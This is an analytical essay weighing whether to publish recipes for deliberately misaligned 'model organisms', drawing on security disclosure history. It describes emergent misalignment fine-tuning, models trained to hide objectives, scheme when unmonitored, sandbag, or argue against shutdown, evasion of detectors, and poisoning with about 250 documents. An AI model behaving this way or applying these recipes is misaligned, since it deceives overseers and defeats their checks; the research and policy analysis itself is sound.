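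The variants were for laboratory use, so critics objected to making them rather than to publishing them. John Hawes, a consultant at the trade journal Virus Bulletin, said there was no need to make them because people were already writing plenty of new viruses (Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006)). A tester could, for example, run a month-old copy of each product against viruses that had appeared since, which would answer much the same question without creating new ones. The Sunbelt Blog also carried the scientific objection that nobody outside the magazine knew whether its variants still worked as viruses, and a product could correctly ignore a broken one. The proper check was to give the samples to another legitimate tester.

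The magazine's defenders also had reasonable arguments. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, its publisher, told InternetNews in *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's 'Dummy Viruses'* that prediction would be unnecessary if companies could update their signatures instantly, but they couldn't. Seltzer (2006) wrote in *Ethics and Virus Testing* that many people in the field had considered such a test without carrying it out. Even Harley (2006), an antivirus researcher who complained to the SANS Institute for calling the test fair, admitted that scanners found known viruses better than unknown ones. Liquidmatrix Security Digest's *AntiVirus Companies Cry Foul* relays a report that more than 100 experts and executives signed a declaration against the test. Many of them worked for companies whose products might do badly in such a test.

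Private sharing would have suited Hidden Tear well. Sen could have given the code to teachers and security companies, and criminals would have had to write their own or find it elsewhere. Private sharing works less well when outsiders ask awkward questions, because the people who decide whom to trust may have something to lose from the answer. The locksmiths had the same conflict of interest when they kept quiet about master keys.

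The ban on creating new specimens is much harder to apply to misalignment research. Hawes could call the magazine's variants unnecessary because criminals supplied so many real ones. Misalignment researchers have no comparable supply of deceptive models, so they train their own, called model organisms. They can restrict who gets a specimen, as the antivirus industry does, but someone has to be allowed to create it first.

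## What decides whether publication favours attack or defence?

AI researchers were already arguing over security's disclosure rules four years before Hubinger and colleagues proposed model organisms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use such models to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

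OpenAI expected some other groups could reproduce the work. It wanted to limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing a somewhat larger model and sharing the two largest with partners who were preparing to deal with misuse. In August it released a version half the size of the full model. By then it had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). It released the full model that November.

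The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the public may have had only versions too weak to be worth misusing.

### Borrowed arguments

OpenAI's critics also took their arguments from security. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that could write fake news articles and detect them. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers argued that defenders have to study the attacks an adversary might use, and that a strong generator makes a strong detector. Grover distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so he thought a serious adversary would build a bigger one instead of waiting for his. His team published the code and the smaller models, but still limited the largest version at first to researchers who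 applied for it, more than 30 teams.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues reproduced many of GPT-2's results with about $50,000 of computing and no previous experience of language modelling. They then released their model. But they had adapted Grover's published code and reused most of its settings, and OpenAI had already described the method. They showed that people can easily copy a result once others have published most of what is needed, but not that they could have done it without those publications.

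Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, he accepted that there were dangers but thought they were a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, where people need access to the tools to guard against them.

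The digital-rights group EFF objected to the term "responsible disclosure". In security the term implies eventual publication, but OpenAI had given no date for a full release, and no vendor could patch the public's tendency to believe fake news. EFF also went too far in saying that no period of delay would reduce the risk, because OpenAI's partners used the delay to measure the threat. A Cornell team, for example, found that readers believed GPT-2's articles nearly as often as New York Times articles. But OpenAI announced the partnerships only in May. When EFF was writing, the company had said only that holding back the model would limit early copying and allow time for discussion.

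### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe examined this dispute and concluded that people on both sides had applied computer security's conclusions to AI without checking whether the conditions behind them held there. They proposed breaking the question into factors that affect how much a publication helps attackers and factors that affect how much it helps defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe call the first factor counterfactual possession, meaning that attackers would have had the knowledge even without publication. An attacker might discover it independently or get it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government running a disinformation campaign may employ researchers who could do the work themselves, but many other wrongdoers could not. Even people skilled enough to rebuild a model from a paper might never have had the original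 idea.

Researchers often argue that if they don't publish, somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise every team can justify publishing by saying that another team will. But a policy that would work if everyone followed it may achieve little if only one team does. For example, OpenAI was still withholding its largest model when the Brown students released theirs.

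The second factor is how well attackers can apply what they read. They have to notice the work, understand it and have whatever else it requires, such as money or data. Knowledge meant for defence can also help them. When Grover's developers threw away every fake article their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many such articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

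Together, these two factors imply that publication most helps people of middling ability, who can use the published work but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its limits depend on what the researchers release. A new idea helps experts who were close to finding it, code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help those who could not pay for the training.

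Money is less of a barrier for misalignment recipes than it was for GPT-2, because fine-tuning a small model is cheap. The data and code probably matter more. Turner and colleagues' improved datasets, for instance, would most help someone who can run a training script but wouldn't have known what to train on.

### What defenders gain

The value of publishing a warning also depends on whether defenders already know about the danger. A warning adds little if everyone can see how an attacker would misuse the technology. The discovery of emergent misalignment was a valuable warning because it surprised the experts.

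The next factor is how many more people will work on a defence because of publication. Publicity can also push people to act on a weakness they already know about. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) ask when governments should publish information that terrorists could use. They note that official reports on weak defences at American nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter security standards.

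For publication to favour defence, there also has to be an effective solution. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, which they don't want to give up. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. A model's openness to fine-tuning is a similar weakness, because people have good reasons to value it.

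The last factor is how much effort it takes to spread the solution. A website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once, while a building manager has to replace master-keyed locks one by one.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this happens more often than with software flaws. Their main reason is that people who misuse AI tend to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. They base this on a few examples rather than a count of cases. They also somewhat overstate how easily software flaws are fixed. They describe patches as quick to make and easy to spread, but organisations in Kenna's data left some flaws unfixed for years.

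Defenders can use misalignment recipes directly, unlike much other dangerous knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. By contrast, in *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many models to have chosen behaviours, then used them to build a tool that makes other fine-tuned models report what they have learned. They could not have built it without ways of producing such models. But this is an argument for giving recipes to people who build such tools, which may not require publishing them.

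Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging a line of research as a whole rather than paper by paper. GPT-2's output was hard to direct, so some people thought the model harmless, but Grover and CTRL soon gave users more control. The first open-weight models with emergent misalignment looked similarly unimpressive until Turner and colleagues found better training data.

### When secrecy works

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, had tackled the general problem in 2004. Programmers said there was no security through obscurity, while soldiers said that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, told the full-disclosure mailing list that both clichés were often wrong. His model asks how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists the four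 situations that result:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In Swire's framework, secrecy makes most sense in the military case and least in the open-source case. The information-sharing case covers knowledge that is valuable to both attackers and defenders, such as what the FBI might pass to the CIA. A recipe for a deceptive model probably belongs there, which suggests sending it to selected defenders. But Swire thought public disclosure had more to offer when there were many users to protect, no way to reach only the friendly ones and nobody who could order them to act. Those conditions describe open-weight models fairly well, so his framework gives reasons for both selective sharing and public disclosure.

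Swire also explained why secrecy protects computers less well than military bases. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the argument, gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the next one will know to walk around it. People who attack mass-market software can easily try again and again, and tell one another what they learn. A hidden camera can stay secret for longer because trespassers can come and go without discovering it.

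This distinction matters more for tools that detect misaligned models than for recipes for making them. An attacker who can download a detector can keep adjusting a model until it passes, so hiding how the detector works gives little protection. Secrecy protects a company more if it runs the detector privately and doesn't tell people why it rejected their models, because its detector is then more like the hidden camera. Such a company could reasonably support publishing a recipe while keeping its own tests secret.

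In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), Adam Shostack praised Swire's model but called it "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranked his variables as high or low without giving numbers. Swire agreed in a reply on the blog that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

### The trouble with privacy reports

Security's disclosure procedure has been hard to transfer even to the neighbouring field of privacy research. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 security papers with 19 privacy papers from leading conferences since 2018. Sixteen of the security papers reported telling everyone responsible for the problems they had found, but only four of the privacy papers did. The sample is small, and the search for privacy papers required a mention of European or Californian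 privacy law, so it favoured studies of legal compliance.

Koch and colleagues argue that the difference may be reasonable, because the usual steps of a disclosure work less well for privacy:

- **Finding a problem.** Security researchers assume that someone will eventually exploit a flaw. A website that breaks a rule about cookies may not harm anyone.
- **Proving it.** A researcher can watch an app send personal data without knowing whether the recipient stores it. Finding out might mean interfering with the recipient's computers.
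- **Choosing whom to tell.** A developer who hears first may escape a fine, while a regulator may impose one. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately told only developers, to spare them financial harm. Kancherla and colleagues drew on earlier research showing that website owners fix more problems when a notice mentions fines.
- **Reporting it.** Companies that expect researchers to find their mistakes may take less care to avoid them.

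Misalignment researchers should find it easier to prove their claims, because they have the model and can demonstrate its behaviour repeatedly. The other difficulties seem to apply. Some recipes produce behaviour that no attacker would want, and it is often unclear whom to tell about the others. Koch and colleagues give no data showing that companies become careless, but an AI developer could similarly be tempted to leave some of its testing to outsiders.

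### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the main factors interact. Suppose publication increases the number of attacks by a fraction *a*. It also prompts a defence that removes a share *d* of the harm on each system that adopts it, and a share *s* of systems do so. If attackers target all systems equally, the average harm per attack falls to 1 − *ds* of its earlier level. Publication therefore multiplies total harm by:

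(1 + *a*)(1 − *ds*)

A result below 1 means that publication reduces harm. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula and are not estimates.

| Case | *a* | *d* | *s* | Harm multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug with a patch | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Master-key flaw | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 |
| Misalignment recipe used on open-weight models | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 0.94 ≈ 1.13 |

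Publication increases attacks on the software bug fivefold, but harm still halves because nine in ten systems get a complete fix. If only seven in ten did, harm would rise by half. The master-key flaw attracts fewer extra attacks and also has a complete fix, but hardly anyone installs it.

Publishing the recipe adds few attacks, but the defence is weak and only 20% of systems adopt it. Publication would break even if it increased attacks by about 6% instead of 20%, or if 56% of systems adopted the defence. Two people could easily disagree by that much about a real recipe, and so reach opposite conclusions about publishing it. The master-key result is more robust, because half of all owners would have to change their locks before publication broke even.

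The formula leaves out the time it takes to adopt a defence. Just after publication nobody has the defence, so harm from the software bug is briefly five times as high. Attackers may also seek out unprotected systems instead of targeting all of them equally. Because the formula multiplies the existing harm, it can't be used if nobody was attacking before, which may be true of many misalignment recipes. A ratio also doesn't show the scale of the harm, and doubling a trivial harm matters less than adding 13% to a catastrophic one.

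Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the general benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, but they acknowledge that these benefits can outweigh a loss of security.

The formula also omits accidental harm, which is a serious gap for misalignment. Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss deliberate misuse, but suggest that a similar analysis would cover careless use. A published recipe could warn companies whose own fine-tuning might go wrong, but it could also lead an inexperienced team to train a dangerous model and fail to contain it. The formula counts neither effect because neither involves an attacker. Yet Hubinger and colleagues proposed model organisms largely to understand unintended misalignment, so a calculation based only on attacks leaves out much of the reason for the research.

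## How have misalignment recipes been released, and what did the releases achieve?

In 2023, safety researchers argued that model organisms were safe to build as long as nobody released them. By 2026, researchers had put dozens of them online, often with the data and code used to make them. Many others have worked with these releases, so we can compare what each team published with what others needed from it.

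### A plan to keep the models private

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* outlined some possible experiments but included no data, code or weights. Hubinger and colleagues argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm, noting that the best of them still failed a test of autonomous replication, the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. They wanted the work to start early because a dangerous tendency does the least harm in the smallest model that can show it. This argument weakens as models improve, and the team said the risks would be worth reviewing again once the research had made progress.

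Keeping organisms private is hard to reconcile with another of the team's aims. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to persuade almost every serious machine-learning researcher that the risks were real, if the evidence bore that out. Their example was the scientific agreement about damage to the ozone layer, which helped governments agree to restrict the chemicals responsible. But scientists are less likely to accept a laboratory's results if they can't check them because the organism is private. The laboratory can let them check by publishing the method instead, but the 2023 safety argument didn't cover publishing methods.

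### Emergent misalignment: everything at once

The releases of 2025 were much more open. Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, published the insecure code they had used as training data and some of the misaligned open-weight models. They couldn't release their most striking model organism, a version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI controls the weights.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues then released their code, three new datasets and all their fine-tuned models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they explain that the best earlier open-weight organism was incoherent so often that its misalignment was hard to isolate. Their own organisms of the same size, 32 billion parameters, were almost always coherent and gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for the earlier one. Even a model with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a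 laptop, did so 9% of the time.

The team password-protected the datasets against web crawlers only after a reader called it "terribly unwise" to leave them in plain text. Someone later couldn't find the published password and had to ask for it, which seems a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of keeping the data out of future models' training.

### What others did with emergent misalignment

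Some researchers used the published work to check the original claim. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code. They tested the models with 240 prompts, while the original headline results relied on eight questions. GPT-4o became misaligned, as before. Only two of the open-weight models did so in both training runs, and three more did in one run. The models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping the training early could have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

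These results seem to conflict with those of Turner and colleagues, who found emergent misalignment in every model they tried. The two teams measured misalignment differently, but the training data probably explains much of the difference in results. Turner and colleagues had noted that insecure code did not misalign the ordinary chat version of their main model, which is why they wrote new datasets. So someone who had read only that insecure code causes misalignment, and tried it on an open-weight model, would usually have failed to reproduce the effect. The later datasets made it much easier for defenders and everyone else to reproduce.

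Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight headline questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to those questions about 20% of the time, but only about 6% of the time to 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. A reader of Turner and colleagues' post noticed that a comparison model, which Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with harmful requests, scored 5.2% on the same 48 questions. On that measure, the insecure-code model was hardly more misaligned than the comparison model. The reader needed only the published figures for this criticism, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had to train models.

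Other researchers used the data to build defences. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model but can't easily tell from their data whether the result will be broadly misaligned. They used four datasets from other researchers, including Betley's, to test five ways for the company to protect its model during training.

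The best defence was to mix harmless examples into the customer's data. Examples chosen at random helped somewhat but made the model's answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues got better results by comparing an ordinary model with several deliberately misaligned ones and choosing examples that were likely under the ordinary model but unlikely under the misaligned ones. To imitate an attack that the company had never seen, they trained the misaligned models without the dataset being tested. This method requires somebody to make misaligned models first, so it is a direct defensive use of a recipe.

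Because OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights, it could study the model's internal activity, which no outsider could do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model on insecure code and looked for signs of misalignment in that activity, since questioning a model may miss forms of misalignment that nobody has thought to ask about. They also estimated how much of a dataset a company would have to check to avoid the problem. OpenAI needed the recipe for this work, but a private copy from Betley and colleagues would have been just as useful to it.

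*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* warns that emergent misalignment gives "bad actors" an easy way to make a model broadly misaligned, but acknowledges that others have found several quick ways to realign one. The warning is reasonable, though few criminals would want such a model. Nobody seems to have reported an attack or accident involving the released datasets or models, though it isn't clear that anyone is looking for one.

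### The auditing game

A model that conceals its objective would be more useful to an attacker, and Anthropic was more cautious with the one it built. In 2025 its researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective when questioned. If a reward model mistakenly gives higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, for example, this version of Claude adds chocolate whether or not it belongs there.

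Anthropic then ran what it called a blind auditing game, in which four teams of researchers tried to discover the model's objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed despite extensive efforts.

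A laboratory might prevent copying by letting outsiders question an organism without giving them the weights. The game suggests that outsiders with such restricted access could miss a hidden aim that others would find. But this evidence comes from one restricted team and one model, and the successful teams had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

Anthropic published an account of the game but didn't release the model, which its researchers kept using internally. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how they replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game any number of times, while a person can't play again after learning the answer. In a separate test, Anthropic hid sabotage in three models and audited them. Its automated agent caught one on its own, and a person reading the most suspicious conversations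 caught the other two.

Britain's AI Security Institute borrowed the idea of the game from Anthropic's published account. One of its teams built models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform in tests, and another team tried to identify them. The teams studied ten detection methods. The institute had the money and skills to build its own models, so a description of the game was enough.

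### The open replication

Other researchers had no organism of this kind to work on until December 2025, when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They rebuilt the organism from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, and released both the model and its training data. Three of the six authors had worked on the original. The team said it released the replication mainly because Anthropic had found the original useful for testing audit methods, and because methods from the game had later informed audits of models Anthropic planned to release.

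The replication also gave reason for caution about the original results. Two methods that had sometimes got the first organism to reveal something about its objective had success rates of nearly zero on the new one. One method asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and had worked in 1.2% of attempts on the first organism. The other has the model complete a sentence about an assistant that is behaving strangely, and had worked in 11.4%.

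Sheshadri and colleagues tried each method 100 times. A method that works 1.2% of the time has about a 30% chance of failing all 100 tries, so the drop from 1.2% to zero could easily be chance. The drop from 11.4% to zero was almost certainly not chance, since a method with that success rate would fail all 100 tries only about once in 200,000 sets. The new organism had a different base model and different training, and either could explain the change. A researcher with only the original organism would have had no reason to suspect that the method was so fragile.

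The team also looked inside the model and found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model exploited flaws in a reward model. Outsiders could not have done this work without the weights. But the team did not run a new auditing game, so it couldn't say whether an auditor who noticed the pattern would have worked out what it meant.

### Fifty-six more organisms

Two organisms are still very few for judging an audit method. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 more, along with their training data and the programs for producing them. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Most are mild, such as flattering users or becoming perkier as a conversation goes on, but others are more troubling, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The team used different methods to give several models the same behaviours, so that others could see whether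 the way a behaviour is instilled affects how hard it is to find.

An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58% with the best of the tools it tried. Across all the tools, its average ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, nine of the 12 tools made the agent do worse than with no tool. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped the agent with one kind of model and hindered it with others.

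*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in clinical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An auditing agent was much more likely to find a bias through conversation if the model tended to state it. A method of altering the model's internal activity helped the agent find racial biases but made it worse at finding age biases.

A developer who tests a tool on only one organism could therefore trust it far too much. Testing on many varied organisms reduces that risk, and few outside teams have the resources to build 56 of their own. Still, all of these models come from narrow fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that this may leave clearer traces than misalignment that develops gradually. Nobody knows which kind of organism most resembles a model that becomes deceptive by accident.

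*AuditBench* released its programs as well as its models, and so also published a fairly general recipe. The models themselves offer an attacker very little, since a trait such as cheerfulness would help few criminals. Someone who wanted to spread a hidden political loyalty might find the method more useful, because they could apply it to a newer model and a loyalty of their choice.

### Three reasons to publish a recipe

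Teams that release organisms don't always explain why they think releasing them is safe, but an October 2026 paper on scheming does. Scheming means behaving well under observation in order to pursue other aims when unobserved. The paper's organism follows a company's rule when it believes somebody is monitoring it, and otherwise breaks the rule to help the user, for instance by recommending a cheaper plan than the company wants to sell.

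*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in its ethics statement that it describes the recipe in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It gives three reasons for publishing anyway. First, the recipe "confers no new capability", because it combines standard techniques that are already public. Second, the model organisms are weak and well-meaning, with no goal that a malicious person would want to give a model. Third, the result is a valuable warning that ordinary training can strengthen scheming without rewarding it, and that the usual tests may not detect this.

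The first reason is weaker than it sounds. The parts of most exploits are also public, and the exploit's writer adds the knowledge of how to combine them. If combining these techniques were obvious, there would have been less to publish. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers who already had the ingredients didn't necessarily have the recipe.

The second is a good argument for releasing the models, but a weaker one for publishing the method, since someone could try to use it with a more harmful goal. That might not work, but the statement's description of the finished models doesn't show whether it would. Even these models had a side effect. Before the final stage of training, one complied with 5.5% of a set of forbidden requests, compared with 0.3% for the model it came from. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues ask people to treat the models as research material, not as safe assistants.

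The third reason is the strongest, but a warning needs only the finding and enough evidence to make it believable. A developer could act on this warning without first building a scheming model, by checking how its own models behave when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them.

The team also wants others to test their detection methods on a realistic target, which requires the models, but it plans to release the models last. It has already released the code, the fine-tuning data, the training configurations and the specifications for generating the remaining training documents. The documents themselves and 14 sets of weights are to follow with a later version of the paper. The team gives no safety reason for this order, so the delay is probably for preparation. Until the weights are released, anyone who wants to test a detector has to build a schemer first, and the materials already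 released provide most of what is needed to build one.

### Withholding the models

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about releasing weights. Their November 2026 paper, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposes a way to detect a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. An auditor briefly trains only a small part of the suspect model on open examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up faster than one that doesn't.

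The team first tested this on five organisms of its own, each with a matching normal model. The organisms misbehave only when told that nobody will review their answers. One leaves out obvious dangers, and another argues against being shut down. Ten standard attempts to provoke the behaviour failed to distinguish the organisms from the normal models, but the new method succeeded for all five.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks in its paper checklist what safeguards apply to data or models with a high risk of misuse. Kane and colleagues answered that they had not released any such models and would not, and that their datasets were too narrow to pose a high risk. They did not say which models, if any, they had in mind. They also marked the question as not applicable, which under the conference's rules means that the paper poses no such risk. Their answer may therefore be a general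 promise rather than a decision about a particular dangerous model.

If the promise covers the five organisms, it achieves little. The team supplied its code and data so that others could reproduce the results, and an appendix explains how the team built each organism. Training one took less than three hours on a single processor. Withholding the weights would stop people who can run a model but can't train one, but would only slightly inconvenience everyone else.

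The checklist encourages teams to release the recipe while withholding the model. If a paper's main contribution is a new model, the checklist asks for either access to the model or a way to reproduce it, such as a dataset or instructions. Either is reasonable for checking a result, but the misuse risks are very different because a recipe can outlast the model it first produced. A team that withholds a worrying model as a precaution may find that publishing instructions for making more is the easiest way to satisfy its reviewers.

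### Could the teams have released less?

Published exploits help defenders test their systems and patches, write detection rules and decide what to fix first. The released organisms have mainly been used to test tools, and they have worked well for that. For example, Kane and colleagues ran their method on seven *AuditBench* models as well as their own, so their results were less likely to depend on having built organisms that happened to suit the method. The weights of those seven models were enough for this purpose, because they wrote new examples of related behaviours instead of using the models' training data.

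A detection rule based on a Heartbleed exploit catches real Heartbleed attacks because criminals send much the same data. A tool that finds flattery researchers planted in a model may or may not find a deceptive aim that a model picked up by accident. Misalignment researchers therefore need more deliberately misaligned models than writers of detection rules need exploits, and should expect to learn less from each one.

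A plain description would have been enough for some of the people who used these releases. Companies could be warned about narrow fine-tuning with only a description, and the AI Security Institute could set up its own game from one. Skilled researchers could also write their own training data after reading about emergent misalignment, as Turner and colleagues did. But if every team writes its own data, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the defences or the datasets. Kaczér and colleagues avoided that problem by testing all their defences on the same published datasets.

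Restricted access would probably have worked for most of the rest. The teams that used the data and models were mostly at universities, AI companies and research programmes, and could have applied for access, as more than 30 teams did for the largest version of Grover. Applying would have taken them some time, but the greater danger is that whoever approves the applications may not welcome the results. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that emergent misalignment was an avoidable product of overtraining, which makes the original discovery less alarming. Researchers shouldn't need the discoverers' permission to test a hypothesis like that.

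I doubt that restricting the emergent misalignment recipe would have prevented much harm, and its open release produced criticism and defences within about a year.

 

Methods for making a model conceal its aims are a harder case, because an attacker has more use for them. Auditors mostly need the weights, and the weights of a small model with a mild quirk are of little use to a criminal. The recipe is more useful to a criminal, who can apply it to a better model, and fewer defenders need it. This suggests releasing the weights of weak model organisms freely and sharing the detailed method on request, which is roughly the reverse of what the two papers from autumn 2026 did.

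The weakness of this arrangement is that organisms go out of date. The results in *AuditBench* depend heavily on how the team built each model, and the main ones come from a single base model. Auditors will need new organisms built in new ways from newer models, so somebody with the recipe will have to keep making them.

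## What would count as a patch for a misalignment recipe?

The case for coordinated disclosure of a misalignment recipe depends on whether anyone can supply the equivalent of a patch. OpenSSL's patch for Heartbleed is a useful standard. It came from one vendor, removed the flaw completely, was easy for website operators to install and soon reached most of them.

No defence against misalignment recipes does all of that, but some come much closer than others, depending mainly on who controls the training. People can apply a recipe to their own copy of an open-weight model, send the recipe's training data to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, or plant the data where another developer will collect it. A developer can also follow a recipe by accident, without knowing what its data will do.

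### Retraining an open-weight model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have taken that release back. A developer cannot change the copies people already have, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that it can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and can publish a safer replacement so that people abandon the old one sooner.

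Even a perfect update would not help, because someone retraining a model to be misaligned would not install the update. Any protection has to be in the model before release and survive that person's attempts to remove it. Researchers have tried to train models to resist tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current protections in minutes. Casper and colleagues think such methods can at best make harmful retraining sufficiently laborious.

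The institute and its collaborators found that removing harmful documents from the original training data could be over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. This works by keeping a model ignorant of a subject, such as biological weapons. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out entire scientific fields can give lasting protection, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to refuse harmful requests, does not. Most misalignment recipes change tendencies, and a model doesn't need rare knowledge to lie or give reckless advice, so there is little for a developer to leave out.

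### Using a company's fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes models for customers has far more control. It receives the training data, runs the training and keeps the weights. It can test the finished model before the customer uses it and withdraw it afterwards. If the company learns of a recipe, it can update its screening once for all customers.

At least one company does screen fine-tuning data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) thanks OpenAI in its acknowledgements for access to fine-tuning "without safety filters" through a programme for researchers, which implies that ordinary customers' data goes through some. The acknowledgements don't describe what the filters catch. A year earlier, a team studying data poisoning used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests containing a secret phrase, and any checks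 OpenAI ran at the time didn't prevent it.

Some recipes should be easy to screen for. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and scored each example with WildGuard, a published classifier for harmful text. A randomly chosen bad example scored as more harmful than a good one 99.98% of the time. A company that knew to look for bad advice would have little trouble catching a dataset like that. Insecure code is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary code with mistakes.

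Testing the finished model can miss misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when the team changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A company that relied on the usual questions would have approved this model, though it might have noticed the poison if it had read the recipes. Hosted fine-tuning therefore needs checks on both the training data and the finished model, and neither check is as complete as OpenSSL's patch.

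### Planting data in someone else's training set

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so anyone who publishes web pages may be able to influence a model. Planting harmful training data is called poisoning. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mostly gave the larger ones proportionally more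 clean text. They also added 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

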